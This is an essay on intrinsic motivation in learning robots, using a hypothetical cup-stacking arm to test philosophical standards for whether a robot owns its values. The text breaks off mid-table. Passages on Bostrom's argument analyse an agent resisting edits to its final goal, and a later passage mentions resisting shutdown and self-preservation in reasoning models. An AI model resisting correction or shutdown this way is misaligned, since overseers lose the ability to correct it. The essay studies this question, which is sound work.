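# Intrinsic motivation in learning robots and how to tell whether a robot has formed its own values

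## Where preferences sit in a learning robot

Psychologists use the term "intrinsic motivation" for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, rather than for a wage, a grade or a prize. Computer scientists took up the idea around 1990, and roboticists followed. Roboticists build robots that earn reward for learning something, improving at something or keeping themselves in working order, without being assigned a task. Such a robot explores its surroundings and over time comes to favour some objects and activities over others, often ones that no engineer had in mind. Engineering and philosophy both bear on whether such a preference can ever count as the robot's own value, and how anyone could tell.

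A hypothetical robot arm with a camera and a gripper sits on a table, within reach of six plastic cups, a ball and a small bell. Its designers have given it a reward for learning but no task. For the first few days it mostly knocks things about. After some weeks of play, when left alone, it goes back to the cups and stacks them, and when the stack falls it starts again. It does this even though the ball and the bell are just as near and nobody has asked for a stack.

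The arm is imaginary, but *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) describes a competition with nearly the same set-up. A simulated arm with a camera and gripper first interacts freely with some objects, without being given a goal or a reward. The organisers then test what it has learned by having it recreate particular arrangements of those objects.

How to interpret the robot's stacking depends on where in the robot the preference for stacking sits. Identifying the possible locations requires knowing the basics of how such a robot learns.

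### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to collect more reward. At each step the robot is in some state, which for the arm means roughly what the camera shows and how its joints are bent. It takes an action, such as closing the gripper, then receives a number called the reward and enters a new state. The rule that picks an action for each state is the robot's policy, and learning means changing the policy so that the robot collects more reward over time. The robot gets only a score for what it did, without being told which action would have been right.

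"More reward over time" needs a definition, and the usual one is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In a toy version of the table, ringing the bell yields a reward of 1 and ends the trial. Stacking takes three actions (grasp a cup, carry it over another, let go), which yield 0, 0 and 2, and then the trial ends. With γ = 0.9, the return from stacking is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so stacking is better than ringing the bell. With γ = 0.5, the return from stacking is only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so ringing the bell is better. The better choice changes only because somebody picked a different γ, since the rewards are the same in both cases.

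Most reinforcement learners also keep a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. If the arm always stacks and γ is 0.9, the correct values are 2 with a cup poised over another, 1.8 with a cup in the gripper and 1.62 at the start. Holding a cup has a high value even though grasping it brought no reward.

The arm has to learn these figures from experience. A common rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards a better-informed one:

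new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for the current state, r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and α (alpha) is the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at 0. The first successful stack raises the estimate for the poised cup to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. The second raises the estimate for the cup in the gripper to 0.45. The estimate for setting out to stack, at the start of the sequence, stays at 0 until the third stack raises it to about 0.20. If the arm has also rung the bell three times, its estimate for ringing is 0.875.

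If the arm now always chose the action with the higher number, it would ring the bell forever and never discover that stacking was the better choice. Practical learners therefore try some actions that look inferior. The arm's preference can also depend on what it did early on and how much it kept exploring, as well as on the reward.

### Reward, value function, goal and habit

The preference for stacking cups could be written into the reward function, the formula that computes the robot's reward. Designers normally write this formula and leave it unchanged for the life of the robot. Evolution did the equivalent work for animals. A robot needs some starting motivation of this kind before it can learn anything by reinforcement. In the example, though, the formula rewards learning and doesn't mention cups. The robot came to stack cups because doing so turned out to be a good way to learn.

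Alternatively, the preference could be in the value function. The arm has learned to assign high expected reward to states with a cup in the gripper, so it steers towards them. These estimates result from the reward, the discount, the policy and the arm's experience so far, and no person writes them. If stacking stopped producing reward, the estimates would fall, but only as the arm returned to those states and received less reward.

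A goal is a particular state of the world that the robot represents and tries to bring about, such as three cups stacked in a tower, which it might represent as an image. In most working robots a user supplies the goal, but in some experimental ones the robot's own program picks it and may change it from one minute to the next. An arm could spend ten minutes trying to build a tower because its program picked that image at random, and such a goal would barely count as a preference.

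Finally, preferences can sit in the policy's trained habits. Thousands of repetitions may leave the arm with a tendency to reach for cups that no longer depends on any current forecast of reward. Adams demonstrated this kind of habit in rats in 1982. He let one group press a lever for food until they had made 100 rewarded presses, and another until they had made 500. He then gave both groups an injection that made the food nauseating to them. The rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed far less when they returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. Those with 500 pressed about as much as before, so their pressing no longer depended on whether they wanted the food.

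So there are four places to look for a robot's preferences, each shaped by different people or processes. The word "value" makes them harder to distinguish. When we ask whether a robot has formed its own values, we mean lasting preferences that guide its choices across different situations. A value function is a set of forecasts, and a robot can hold millions of them without having any lasting preference.

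The four places may not be the only ones where preferences sit. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warns against equating motivation with the reward function. A robot may also have built-in behaviours, and it may contain several learning components with competing objectives and some mechanism to arbitrate between them.

### Intrinsic is not the same as internal

Barto's chapter shows why the source of a reward, whether a user supplied it or the robot generated it, does not settle whether the preference belongs to the user or the robot.

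The standard diagram of reinforcement learning shows an environment sending reward to an agent. Barto points out that the agent is only the component that does the reward-based learning, and that its environment includes the rest of the robot. Many readers instead take the agent to be the whole robot and conclude that reward always comes from outside. But the part that computes the reward, which Barto calls the critic, corresponds to something in an animal's nervous system rather than in the world around it. When a pat on the head triggers a reward signal, for example, the animal's brain produces that signal.

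It is almost trivially true that a robot's rewards are computed inside the robot. Suppose a user wants cups put in a dishwasher, and a robot arm gets a reward of 1 for each cup it puts there. Code on the arm's own computer calculates that reward using images from the arm's camera. If being computed inside the robot made a reward intrinsic, every reward would be intrinsic.

Barto also rejects the idea that events outside the organism trigger extrinsic rewards and events inside it trigger intrinsic ones, because internal states constantly shape the response to outside things. He cites an experiment by Mollenauer, who trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food and then tested some of them when they were not hungry. Those rats slowed down at once, before they could have learned that the food was now worth less to them. Curiosity, which people generally count as intrinsic, also usually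 needs an external object.

The ordinary psychological distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation still holds. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with two students, one who does the mathematics homework out of interest and one who does it for the grade. Barto thinks this everyday definition is adequate for most purposes, but he sees the two kinds of motivation as lying on a continuum. Rewards for eating, which people call extrinsic, have a short and reliable connection to an animal's reproductive success, while the connection is long and uncertain for rewards for play and exploration, which people call intrinsic.

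Robots do not reproduce, so Baldassarre adapts the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation to them by replacing evolutionary success with the user's purposes. An extrinsic motivation measures how far the robot has accomplished the user's goals, and is useful immediately. An intrinsic motivation drives the robot to acquire knowledge and skills that become useful later, if at all. It most typically works by measuring what other parts of the robot's controller have learned.

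For a robot, an intrinsic reward depends on the robot's own learning, skill or internal state, and not on success at a task that someone else has set. An extrinsic reward is given for achieving a result that a designer or user has chosen. Writers disagree about how to class hunger and its robotic counterpart, a low battery. Baldassarre classes hunger as extrinsic because it serves to acquire a material resource. Under the definition above, a reward for recharging is intrinsic because it depends on the robot's internal state. One could object that a designer who rewards a full battery has also chosen a result. This seems a fair objection and a good illustration of why Barto gave up on a clear boundary between the two.

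Baldassarre has changed how he distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic motivation. In an earlier definition, extrinsic motivations respond to needs in the body and intrinsic ones to knowledge in the brain. *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* quotes this definition and objects that it leaves no explicit role for appraising the environment. His 2019 account includes such appraisal, so the smell of prey can drive an extrinsic motivation just as an empty stomach can.

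In Barto's picture, the rest of the robot counts as part of the learner's environment, so the reward formula can take the robot's memories, its predictions and even its current policy and value function as inputs. A designer needs inputs like these to reward a robot for learning.

### From psychology to robots that play

The psychology behind these methods grew out of a dispute about drives. In the 1940s Clark Hull held that all behaviour comes from bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Whatever reduces a need is rewarding, and other things become rewarding only by association with it. On this view, a child who likes stacking cups must have learned to associate cups with something like food or comfort.

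Experiments suggested that animals do not act only to meet needs such as hunger and thirst. Barto's survey of the evidence describes hungry rats that preferred exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, rats that crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys learned to undo a complicated mechanical latch by handling it for many hours, without being rewarded with food or water.

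Two observations count against the idea that exploration is rewarding because of an association with food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to form the association. A reward that works by association also normally loses its force unless it is occasionally paired with the original reward, whereas the chance to explore keeps its appeal.

One response was to add new drives to the list, such as curiosity and manipulation. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, argued that this would stretch the concept of a drive past recognition. Exploration corrects no deficit in the body's tissues. It has no climax comparable to eating, and it tends to fade out gradually. Exploring animals also seek out the novelty that is supposed to arouse the drive, although drive theory predicts that they should try to reduce the drive. White proposed instead a general motivation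 to deal effectively with one's surroundings, which he called effectance, and he named the result competence. He thought the drive theorists were partly right, and in his account effectance fills the "spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". A robot arm with a charged battery and no task is in a similar state.

Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find an earlier version of this idea in Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause". But the field lacked a good way to measure intrinsic motivation. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), three experiments that Edward Deci published in 1971 provided one by assessing it from people's behaviour, although the experiments were far from definitive. Deci also studied what happens when people are paid for an activity they already like. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* reports that the external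 reward undermines intrinsic motivation under some circumstances. Deci and Ryan (2000) later built a broader theory around three psychological needs, which are competence, relatedness to other people and autonomy.

Of these three, roboticists have used competence the most. White used "autonomy" to mean the extent to which an organism can control its environment. An arm that can stack any cup in reach has gained some autonomy in this sense, but the preference for stacking may or may not be its own.

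Intrinsic motivation entered computing in 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber showed how to implement curiosity in a learning program. His key observation was that the same algorithm that learns to reach ordinary goals can produce curiosity if it is given a different reward. In 2004 Barto, Singh and Chentanez connected reinforcement learning to White's idea of competence, aiming to build up a stock of reusable skills. Much of the early work took place in developmental robotics, which tries to have robots learn over long periods, somewhat as infants do, including things their engineers did not foresee.

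Schmidhuber and Barto disagree about what intrinsic motivation is for. Schmidhuber thinks it exists to improve the learner's model of the world, and that control follows from that. Barto thinks control comes first and prediction is useful only when it serves control. He leaves the dispute open, but it matters for the arm because a robot that seeks better predictions may lose interest in a cup it understands but still handles badly.

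### Novelty, surprise and competence

Researchers usually sort intrinsic rewards into three families. A novelty reward depends on whether, and how often, the robot has met something before, according to its memory. A surprise reward depends on how far an outcome differed from the robot's prediction. A competence reward depends on how well the robot can bring about some goal, or how much it has improved at doing so.

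Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* that novelty and surprise are different, though people often confuse them. If a bell that the arm has struck a thousand times fails to ring one day, the failure is surprising even though the bell is not novel. The distinction seems to matter in people too. *Novelty is not surprise* fitted a reinforcement learning model to the choices people made in a sequential decision task, and found that novelty drove them to explore, while surprise changed how fast they revised what they had learned.

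Competence rewards presuppose goals, as Baldassarre notes, so a robot that learns without a user needs some way to generate its own goals. Some intrinsic rewards fall outside the three families, such as rewards for keeping the battery charged or for having a large influence on what the robot will sense next.

Baldassarre observes that hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, whereas motivations that depend on learning something tend to go away for good once the robot has learned it, unless it forgets. An arm rewarded only for learning should therefore eventually stop stacking cups, so it is puzzling that the arm is still stacking them after several weeks.

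There are several possible reasons. Six-cup towers may still fall often enough that the arm has something left to learn and still earns reward. The reward may have stopped, but the value function hasn't caught up. The program that picks goals may keep picking towers, or the policy may have become a habit, as happened with Adams's overtrained rats. These would all look the same to someone watching the arm, but they lead to different predictions. If the arm is still learning, it should move on once the towers stop falling. If it has a habit, it may keep reaching for cups even when stacking has become pointless. If it has a value, the preference should also show up in unfamiliar situations, such as when the arm has wooden blocks instead of cups.

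Suppose it does show up there. The designers never asked for stacking, and their code doesn't mention it. But they chose the reward, built a gripper that happens to suit cups, and put the cups on the table. A second arm with the same program but a less lucky first week might have ended up at the bell instead. Is stacking then the robot's own value, or is it still the designers' value, reached indirectly?

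## Deciding what "its own values" would mean

To test whether stacking is the arm's own value, an engineer first has to define "own." The engineer could search the arm's log for goals that no user supplied, trace how the preference for stacking came about, check whether stacking helps the arm keep running, or test whether the arm could give up stacking. The same arm might pass some of these checks and fail others, because they rest on different ideas of ownership.

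In a modest sense, a value is self-generated if its content depends on the robot's own choices and history and can't be worked out from the robot's design. The arm's preference for stacking probably qualifies, since a second arm with the same program might have come to prefer the bell. But the scratches on the arm's gripper also depend on its choices and history, so owning a value must require something more. Writers disagree about what else a robot would need.

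Much of the disagreement is about the word "autonomy". Roboticists call a machine autonomous if it perceives its surroundings, learns from experience and acts without an operator. Hakli and Mäkelä note in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that philosophers usually require more, including a capacity to choose one's own goals. A self-driving car meets the roboticists' definition even though its designers chose its purpose. For this reason, Totschnig (2020) finds the roboticists' usage "oddly weak" in *Fully Autonomous AI*.

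People's intuitions about autonomy also conflict. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, described two camps in artificial intelligence. One held that an agent is less autonomous the more its surroundings determine what it does, and the other that an agent following a plan built into it beforehand is a mere puppet. Both camps would doubt the arm's autonomy, because the cups on the table and the reward formula in its code both shaped its preference. Boden thought the two intuitions could be reconciled. Since every preference has causes both inside and outside the agent, a workable standard has to say which causes count against ownership.

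### Making goals and making laws

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, count a machine as autonomous if it generates its own goals. They distinguish goals from motivations, which are standing preferences that give rise to goals without describing any particular state of the world. Their example of a motivation is greed, which might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

In their simplest design, each motivation is a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is a number for its strength, and b records whether that strength is fixed. Suppose the arm has curiosity at a fixed strength of 0.6 and hunger at a variable strength, now 0.2. If the strongest motivation takes control, the arm searches its known goals for the one that would most satisfy curiosity, perhaps building a tower one cup taller than the last. As the battery runs down, hunger climbs past 0.6, and the arm generates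 the goal of plugging itself in, which, like the tower, no user assigned.

The definition explains where goals start. For Luck and colleagues, anything that serves somebody's goal is an agent, so even a cup is an agent while it holds someone's tea. A robot that rivets panels onto an aircraft is an agent in the same way. But if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would have no beginning. It begins with autonomous agents, which generate their own goals. The riveting robot would be autonomous if it had motivations such as hunger and achievement. Autonomy is therefore all-or-nothing, because it depends only on whether a machine can generate goals.

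This standard is easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its "hunger" entry gets high enough would pass. The standard also leaves open where the motivations come from. Luck and colleagues say we can regard them as innate, and recommend that designers choose ones that will constrain and guide the agent. A goal generated this way also doesn't have to last, so a log full of such goals would not show that the robot has a value. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) applies a similar standard to present-day AI agents, which it says generate, rank and modify their own objectives. It calls this kind of purpose operational and makes no metaphysical claim for it, which seems to be as much as such evidence supports.

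Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, required much more of an autonomous robot. He argued that biology, philosophy, ethics and law all understand autonomy as making one's own law, that roboticists had lost this concept by using the word loosely, and that existing robots were at best self-regulating. A thermostat is self-regulating because it holds a room at 20 degrees without help, but someone else chose 20. To make its own law, it would also have to choose the temperature. Likewise, the arm adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward for learning, but it cannot change what earns reward.

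Smithers also thought that robots would need to make their own laws to be useful in the places where people live and work, because these places have a stable overall layout but robots keep meeting new situations in them. This prediction now looks wrong, since self-driving cars cope with uncontrolled streets while their purpose stays fixed. Anyone who wants robots to make their own laws therefore needs a reason other than making them competent.

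It is also unclear how a robot could make its first law. If it chooses the law using a preference it already has, something else must have supplied that preference. If it chooses without any preference, the choice is arbitrary, and an arbitrary law is hardly more the robot's own than one an engineer typed in.

### Reflection and the fixed final goal

A robot might avoid this puzzle if it could examine the preferences it started with and then keep or change them. Gerald Dworkin, whom Hakli and Mäkelä quote, defines autonomy as a second-order capacity of this kind, in which people reflect critically on their first-order desires and can identify with them or change them in light of higher-order preferences and values.

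Hakli and Mäkelä illustrate such a change with a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uncomfortable with killing, starts to question his aims, goes through an identity crisis and ends up as a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether we can even imagine a similar story about a robot, such as one that got bored with factory work and took up mathematics.

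The arm would need three things it lacks: a representation of its own preference for stacking, a further preference to judge it by, and a way for that judgement to alter it. If the arm's value estimates for stacking fall because stacking no longer earns reward, its preference changes without the arm having considered it.

Even a robot that could reflect might refuse to change what it ultimately pursues. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known argument for this, building on Stephen Omohundro's work on tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless something counteracts them. The argument concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. A learning robot's reward is closer to a final goal than a temporary target such as a three-cup tower is. An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it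 has a reason to prevent the goal from changing.

Suppose, unlike in the earlier example, that the arm's final goal is to build towers, and that it can predict what would happen if someone edited its code. It expects to build 1,000 towers in the coming year if its code is left alone, but to ring the bell 1,000 times and build none if the proposed edit is made. The arm has to compare these futures using its current goal, so the score is 1,000 to 0 and it resists the edit. The value its new goal would give to ringing the bell doesn't affect the comparison.

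Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. An agent that others do not trust might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they will deal with it. An agent might also change its goals because someone else wants it to, or because it already wants to be moved by certain values, such as compassion. It might drop part of a goal to save storage space if that part would hardly ever affect a decision. People sometimes knowingly change their final goals too. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake.

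The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which Bostrom expects intelligent agents to revise routinely. For an arm rewarded for learning, stacking is more like a subgoal. So even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect the arm's preference for cups to stay fixed.

Totschnig also rejects the argument for final goals. He first considers the objection that people change their ultimate aims, so machines should be able to as well. Defenders can reply that people are badly programmed, with a jumble of instincts and social influences and no clear final goal to begin with. He also considers the objection that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence, to which defenders can reply that this may be true only of human intelligence. Totschnig grants that these replies have some force. His main objection is that an agent can't keep its goals separate from its picture of the world,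 because that picture affects both what a goal means to the agent and whether the agent regards it as valid.

The point about meaning draws on Steve Petersen's discussion of Bostrom's example of an AI that sets out to make as many paper clips as possible. If the AI has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it, it has to decide whether the objects it keeps making still count as paper clips, and its answer will determine what it does. Totschnig thinks more precise wording doesn't remove the difficulty, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. Someone who received an order today phrased in terms of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, would have to decide whether to reinterpret the order or give it up.

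This seems right, and it can happen in quite simple robots. If the arm recognises towers with a learned classifier, further learning could lead it to count a leaning heap as a tower, and it would start to build heaps. Defenders of the argument could say that the goal is nominally the same. Totschnig thinks reinterpreting a goal amounts in practice to the agent determining its own, but that goes too far for the arm, whose classifier might drift because the lighting changed.

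Totschnig's more ambitious argument is that a general AI, one that understands the world as broadly as people do, would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal's validity depends on some value or principle, and it would adopt only goals that seemed valid according to values it recognised. Totschnig expects this to happen whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

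Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but he would still need to show that a general AI must care whether its goals are justified, and Bostrom would dispute that. Seeing that a goal lacks justification means forming a belief, and David Hume held that a belief alone cannot move anyone to act. Bostrom doesn't rely entirely on Hume. He also points out that an agent could be excellent at planning and prediction but lack whatever faculty makes moral facts motivating. Such an agent could know that its goal was pointless and pursue it anyway. Totschnig argues only that a fully autonomous AI is possible in principle, and doesn't claim that anyone could build one today.

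Other arguments against the idea that final goals stay fixed assume less. Dennis (2020), a computer scientist replying to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, argues that an agent that would never knowingly alter its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for it, might still alter it by mistake, because no predictive model is perfect. Real systems also have limited time and memory, so they may settle for a good enough action. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that changing a goal isn't irrational, because an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This may well show that an agent is rationally permitted to change its goal, but a machine built to score every option by its present goal would still reject the edit in the tower example.

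A goal that changes by accident is a poor example of self-government, so the routes Dennis identifies are more useful for prediction than for understanding ownership. She is more helpful on what ownership might require when she describes a system with a fixed main aim, such as serving humanity, that adopts and drops lesser aims, such as making paper clips, as circumstances change. She doubts that such a system is only weakly autonomous and expects many people would call it fully autonomous. The arm has the same structure on a small scale, with a fixed reward for learning and changing preferences for cups or bells.

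To meet Dworkin's standard, a robot has to change or keep a preference because of how it judged that preference. This is easier to look for in an agent run by a pretrained model, a large neural network already trained on human text or images. Some experiments let such agents rewrite a list of their own values. But if a robot's designers also supplied the higher-order preferences it judges by, reflection may only apply one installed preference to another.

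### Something to lose

Willem Haselager, whom Hakli and Mäkelä cite on the gap between roboticists' and philosophers' notions of autonomy, hoped to narrow that gap by asking what makes a goal one's own. He proposed that a system's goals are its own because it has a body that it must continually work to keep stable.

Enactive theories of the mind offer a similar answer. They hold that a creature perceives and thinks through its body and in its surroundings, not just by processing data in its head. Enactive writers often ground autonomy in autopoiesis, Greek for self-production. A living cell keeps rebuilding its own parts, and if it stops, it dies. Things can therefore go well or badly for the cell without anyone having set a standard for it.

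Rafiee and Sutton (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. Their assessment of reinforcement learning deserves attention because Sutton wrote the standard textbook on the subject with Barto. They ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour, and whether the criteria come from the system itself. A program trained on labelled pictures does not evaluate itself, because the labels determine which answers count as right. A thermostat registers how far the temperature is from its target, but only at the present moment. A reinforcement learner can judge an action by what the action eventually leads to, but its criteria still come from outside, as a reward function.

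They see intrinsic rewards as a step towards criteria that belong to the agent. But they conclude that artificial agents have not yet achieved full autonomy in the enactive sense, where the standards of success arise from the agent's own organisation.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) explains how living things came to have such standards. A bacterium changes direction when the concentration of food drops or that of poison rises. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, so its sense of taste quickly and safely prevents a behavior that natural selection would otherwise weed out by killing the animals that do it. Evolution added more and more of these internal stand-ins for selection, some of them quite abstract. Heylighen thinks even people's sense of beauty or fairness has roots in old biological instincts.

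Heylighen argues that AI has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". Its preferences come from training data and from the people who design and use it. It doesn't produce its own parts, and if its power failed, it would stop without doing anything to restore it. But he defines values in general as systematic preferences, which an AI can have. So his objection is to calling those values the AI's own, and a robot that showed a lasting preference for stacking would not refute it.

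Heylighen is mostly writing about language models that run in data centres, where staff keep the power on. A robot that drives to its own charger does act to restore its power supply. Designers can also give it a homeostatic reward, one for keeping quantities such as battery charge or temperature near a set level. But if they reversed a sign in the formula so that it rewarded emptying the battery, the robot would learn to do that as readily as it had learned to recharge, and nothing else in the robot would prevent it. The reward therefore seems to reflect the designers' stake in keeping the robot going, rather than a stake of the robot's own. An empty battery also isn't much like death, since anyone can plug the robot in again.

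Perhaps a robot that had to repair its own joints or permanently lose their use would be in a position more like an animal's. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should refer to its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. If learned skills count, practising with cups might be a form of self-maintenance, and the arm would come much closer to meeting the standard.

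Avoiding shutdown would not prove that a robot had a stake of this kind. Bostrom points out that an agent that places no value on its own survival will often protect itself anyway, because it can't pursue its goals once it is gone. A robot arm might resist being unplugged only because it can't stack cups without power. Sekatskaya argues in *Against Coercion* (2026) that current reasoning models already meet the criteria for self-preservation. Heylighen could accept that they behave this way and still deny that they have inherent values, because he is asking where the behaviour comes from.

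Stacking does nothing for the arm's battery or motors. But if a value had to help keep people alive to count as their own, most people's love of chess would not be their own. Heylighen avoids this result by counting abstract human values that have grown out of more basic ones. An engineer who applies the bodily standard to a robot therefore has to find out what the robot's value grew from, and examining the robot as it is now may not be enough.

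### Twins with different histories

Alfred Mele argues that history matters in this way. Hakli and Mäkelä quote his story of two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to replace Beth's hierarchy of values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it, and she fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

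Mele says Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are alike in every relevant psychological respect. If he is right, Dworkin's capacity for reflection can't be enough for autonomy, because Beth has it and her reflection now supports the values the brainwashers gave her.

This kind of case is routine with robots. Suppose the arm learns to stack cups over several weeks, and an engineer then copies its memory file into a new arm of the same make. The two arms now have identical value functions and policies, so neither testing their behavior nor inspecting their networks could tell them apart. But the copy hasn't made any choices yet, so it can't have generated the value of stacking through its own choices. The engineer would need the training records to know which arm was which.

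Mele gives a more exact condition, using "pro-attitude" as a general term for wanting, valuing or preferring something. An agent has a pro-attitude authentically only if the agent is not compelled to have it, or arranged the compulsion. Someone who paid a hypnotist to make them hate cigarettes might count as having arranged it. A pro-attitude is compelled only if it is practically "unsheddable", meaning that the agent's psychological make-up prevents the agent from voluntarily creating conditions in which the agent could get rid of the attitude or greatly weaken it.

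Unlike Beth, who had her own values before the brainwashers bypassed them, a new robot has no values to bypass. Mele covers this case by imagining a devil that creates an agent with certain unsheddable attitudes and reasons for endorsing them. He regards these attitudes as compelled, even though the agent had no control over its mental life for the devil to override. He says the same of attitudes that someone engineers after an agent comes into existence but before it has any relevant control over its mental life, which is roughly how engineers set up a learning robot.

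### Can anything that grows from an installed reward be the robot's own?

Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's account to argue that robots cannot be morally responsible. Philosophers who argue for this usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä assume for the sake of argument that robots have all such capacities, including emotions and critical reflection on values. They argue that a robot could still fail to be responsible because of how it got those capacities.

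They start from an earlier argument of Mäkelä's about groups such as companies. A group can have attitudes that differ from those of its members, but the members created it for their own purpose, and it acts only through them. Robots are different, since they can act without continuous human control. So Hakli and Mäkelä need an argument that concerns how a robot starts out, and it runs roughly as follows:

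1. A robot will not do anything, or learn anything, unless it has some objective, such as a reward to maximise.
2. Its designers install that objective.
3. The robot cannot shed it.
4. An attitude that an agent cannot shed, and acquired without any control over the matter, is compelled and therefore not authentic.
5. What is rooted in a compelled attitude is not authentic either.

They state the final step in terms of responsibility for actions, but if the argument works for actions, it should also work for learned values like stacking. They add that whether the robot learns or comes fully programmed makes no difference, since designers must program some attitudes in either case.

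The easiest premise to defend is that a robot needs a starting motivation. If every reward in the arm's learning rule is 0 and every estimate starts at 0, the estimates will stay at 0 forever, and the arm will never learn to prefer the cups to the bell. The claim that it would do nothing at all is a little strong, since it might still move at random or run built-in routines. People don't choose their starting motivation either. Children explore soon after birth without having decided to be curious. So an unchosen starting motivation can't by itself rule out having values of one's own, because then nobody would have any.

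Designers usually install a robot's reward, though simulated evolution can shape it instead. Hakli and Mäkelä say that their argument doesn't depend on designers, because Mele's notion of compulsion doesn't require anyone to do the compelling. The argument therefore covers robots with evolved rewards, but it also seems to cover people, which is a problem for it. Natural selection gave us hunger and a dislike of pain before we had any control over our mental lives, and we can't shed them at will.

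Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the comparison with genes and upbringing. They answer that only some kinds of outside causes undermine autonomy. But if their argument doesn't require a manipulator, they need some other feature that makes engineering worse for autonomy than natural selection, and they don't supply one. If it does require a manipulator, it may not apply to robots whose rewards evolved.

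The missing feature may be whether someone intended the agent to have that particular value. The dean wanted Beth to love philosophy, and the brainwashers made sure she did. The arm's designers wanted it to learn, and would probably have been just as satisfied if it had taken up the bell. An engineer who writes a reward for stacking cups is much more like the dean. On this view, how much a reward compromises a robot's values depends on how specific a value its designers intended.

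The claim that a robot cannot get rid of its reward is true of the arm, which has no action that would alter the formula, but it need not be true of every robot. An engineer could let a robot edit its own code, and Totschnig thinks a general AI might come to reject its original goal. If Bostrom is right, though, most agents that could change their final goals would have no reason to do so. Mele's condition concerns what an agent's own make-up prevents it from doing voluntarily, so a robot that could edit its reward but would always decide against it might still count as compelled.

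A preference can fall short of being authentically one agent's without being another's. Someone's hunger may be compelled in Mele's sense, but it would be odd to say that it belonged to somebody else. Similarly, even if a reward that a robot can't shed is compelled and therefore inauthentic, it doesn't follow that stacking is really the designers' value, since they never cared about stacked cups. Many of the preferences that robots learn may be best described this way, as belonging authentically to no one.

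The weakest premise is the last one, that whatever is rooted in a compelled attitude shares its defect. A robot may be able to drop a derived value even if it can't drop the reward that produced it. Under a reward for learning, the arm could lose interest in cups once its towers stopped falling and turn to the bell while the reward formula stayed the same. The same reward can also produce different values in different arms. And if the premise held in general, a mathematician whose love of algebra grew out of childhood curiosity wouldn't authentically love algebra.

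Hakli and Mäkelä's mercenary is a good counterexample. They present him as able to shed the values he took over from his father. The change began with his discomfort about killing, and he presumably never chose to be someone who feels it. He dropped a derived value by relying on a root that he kept.

They can reply that, in Mele's sense, an agent sheds an attitude voluntarily. The mercenary thought about his life and changed it, whereas the arm's interest in cups would fade as the reward disappeared. So the arm's preference is changeable but not sheddable. To shed it, the arm would have to recognise that it kept returning to the cups and take steps to stop, for instance by pushing them out of reach so that it would practise something else. If an arm ever did this for the right reason, that would be strong evidence, and engineers could look for it without settling whether the arm is conscious.

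The argument is therefore convincing for a robot with a reward for stacking cups and much less so for one with a reward for learning. It is also about moral responsibility, which may well require more than owning a value does. A dog can have a favourite stick that no one trained it to like, and we can call that preference its own without holding the dog responsible for anything.

Sekatskaya considers what an agent is like now and over time, rather than where it came from. She is a compatibilist, so she thinks an agent can act freely even if causes beyond its control made it what it is. In her view, future models will be genuine agents capable of free action if they respond to reasons, persist as the same agent over time and have a stable personality. Beth responds to reasons after the brainwashing, so a compatibilist of this kind might have to call her free. But Sekatskaya's condition of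 continuity over time may rule that out, since Beth's values changed overnight through no reasoning of her own. An arm that developed its preference gradually would meet this condition better than one that suddenly acquired it from a copied file.

### What would count as evidence

Designers who say a robot has formed its own value should specify which of these standards they mean. Some require training records and others require an experiment, and behaviour alone would satisfy very few of them.

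| Standard | Evidence that would meet it | The stacking arm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated value, the minimum claim | Robots with the same design and different histories end up with different lasting preferences | Probably passes |
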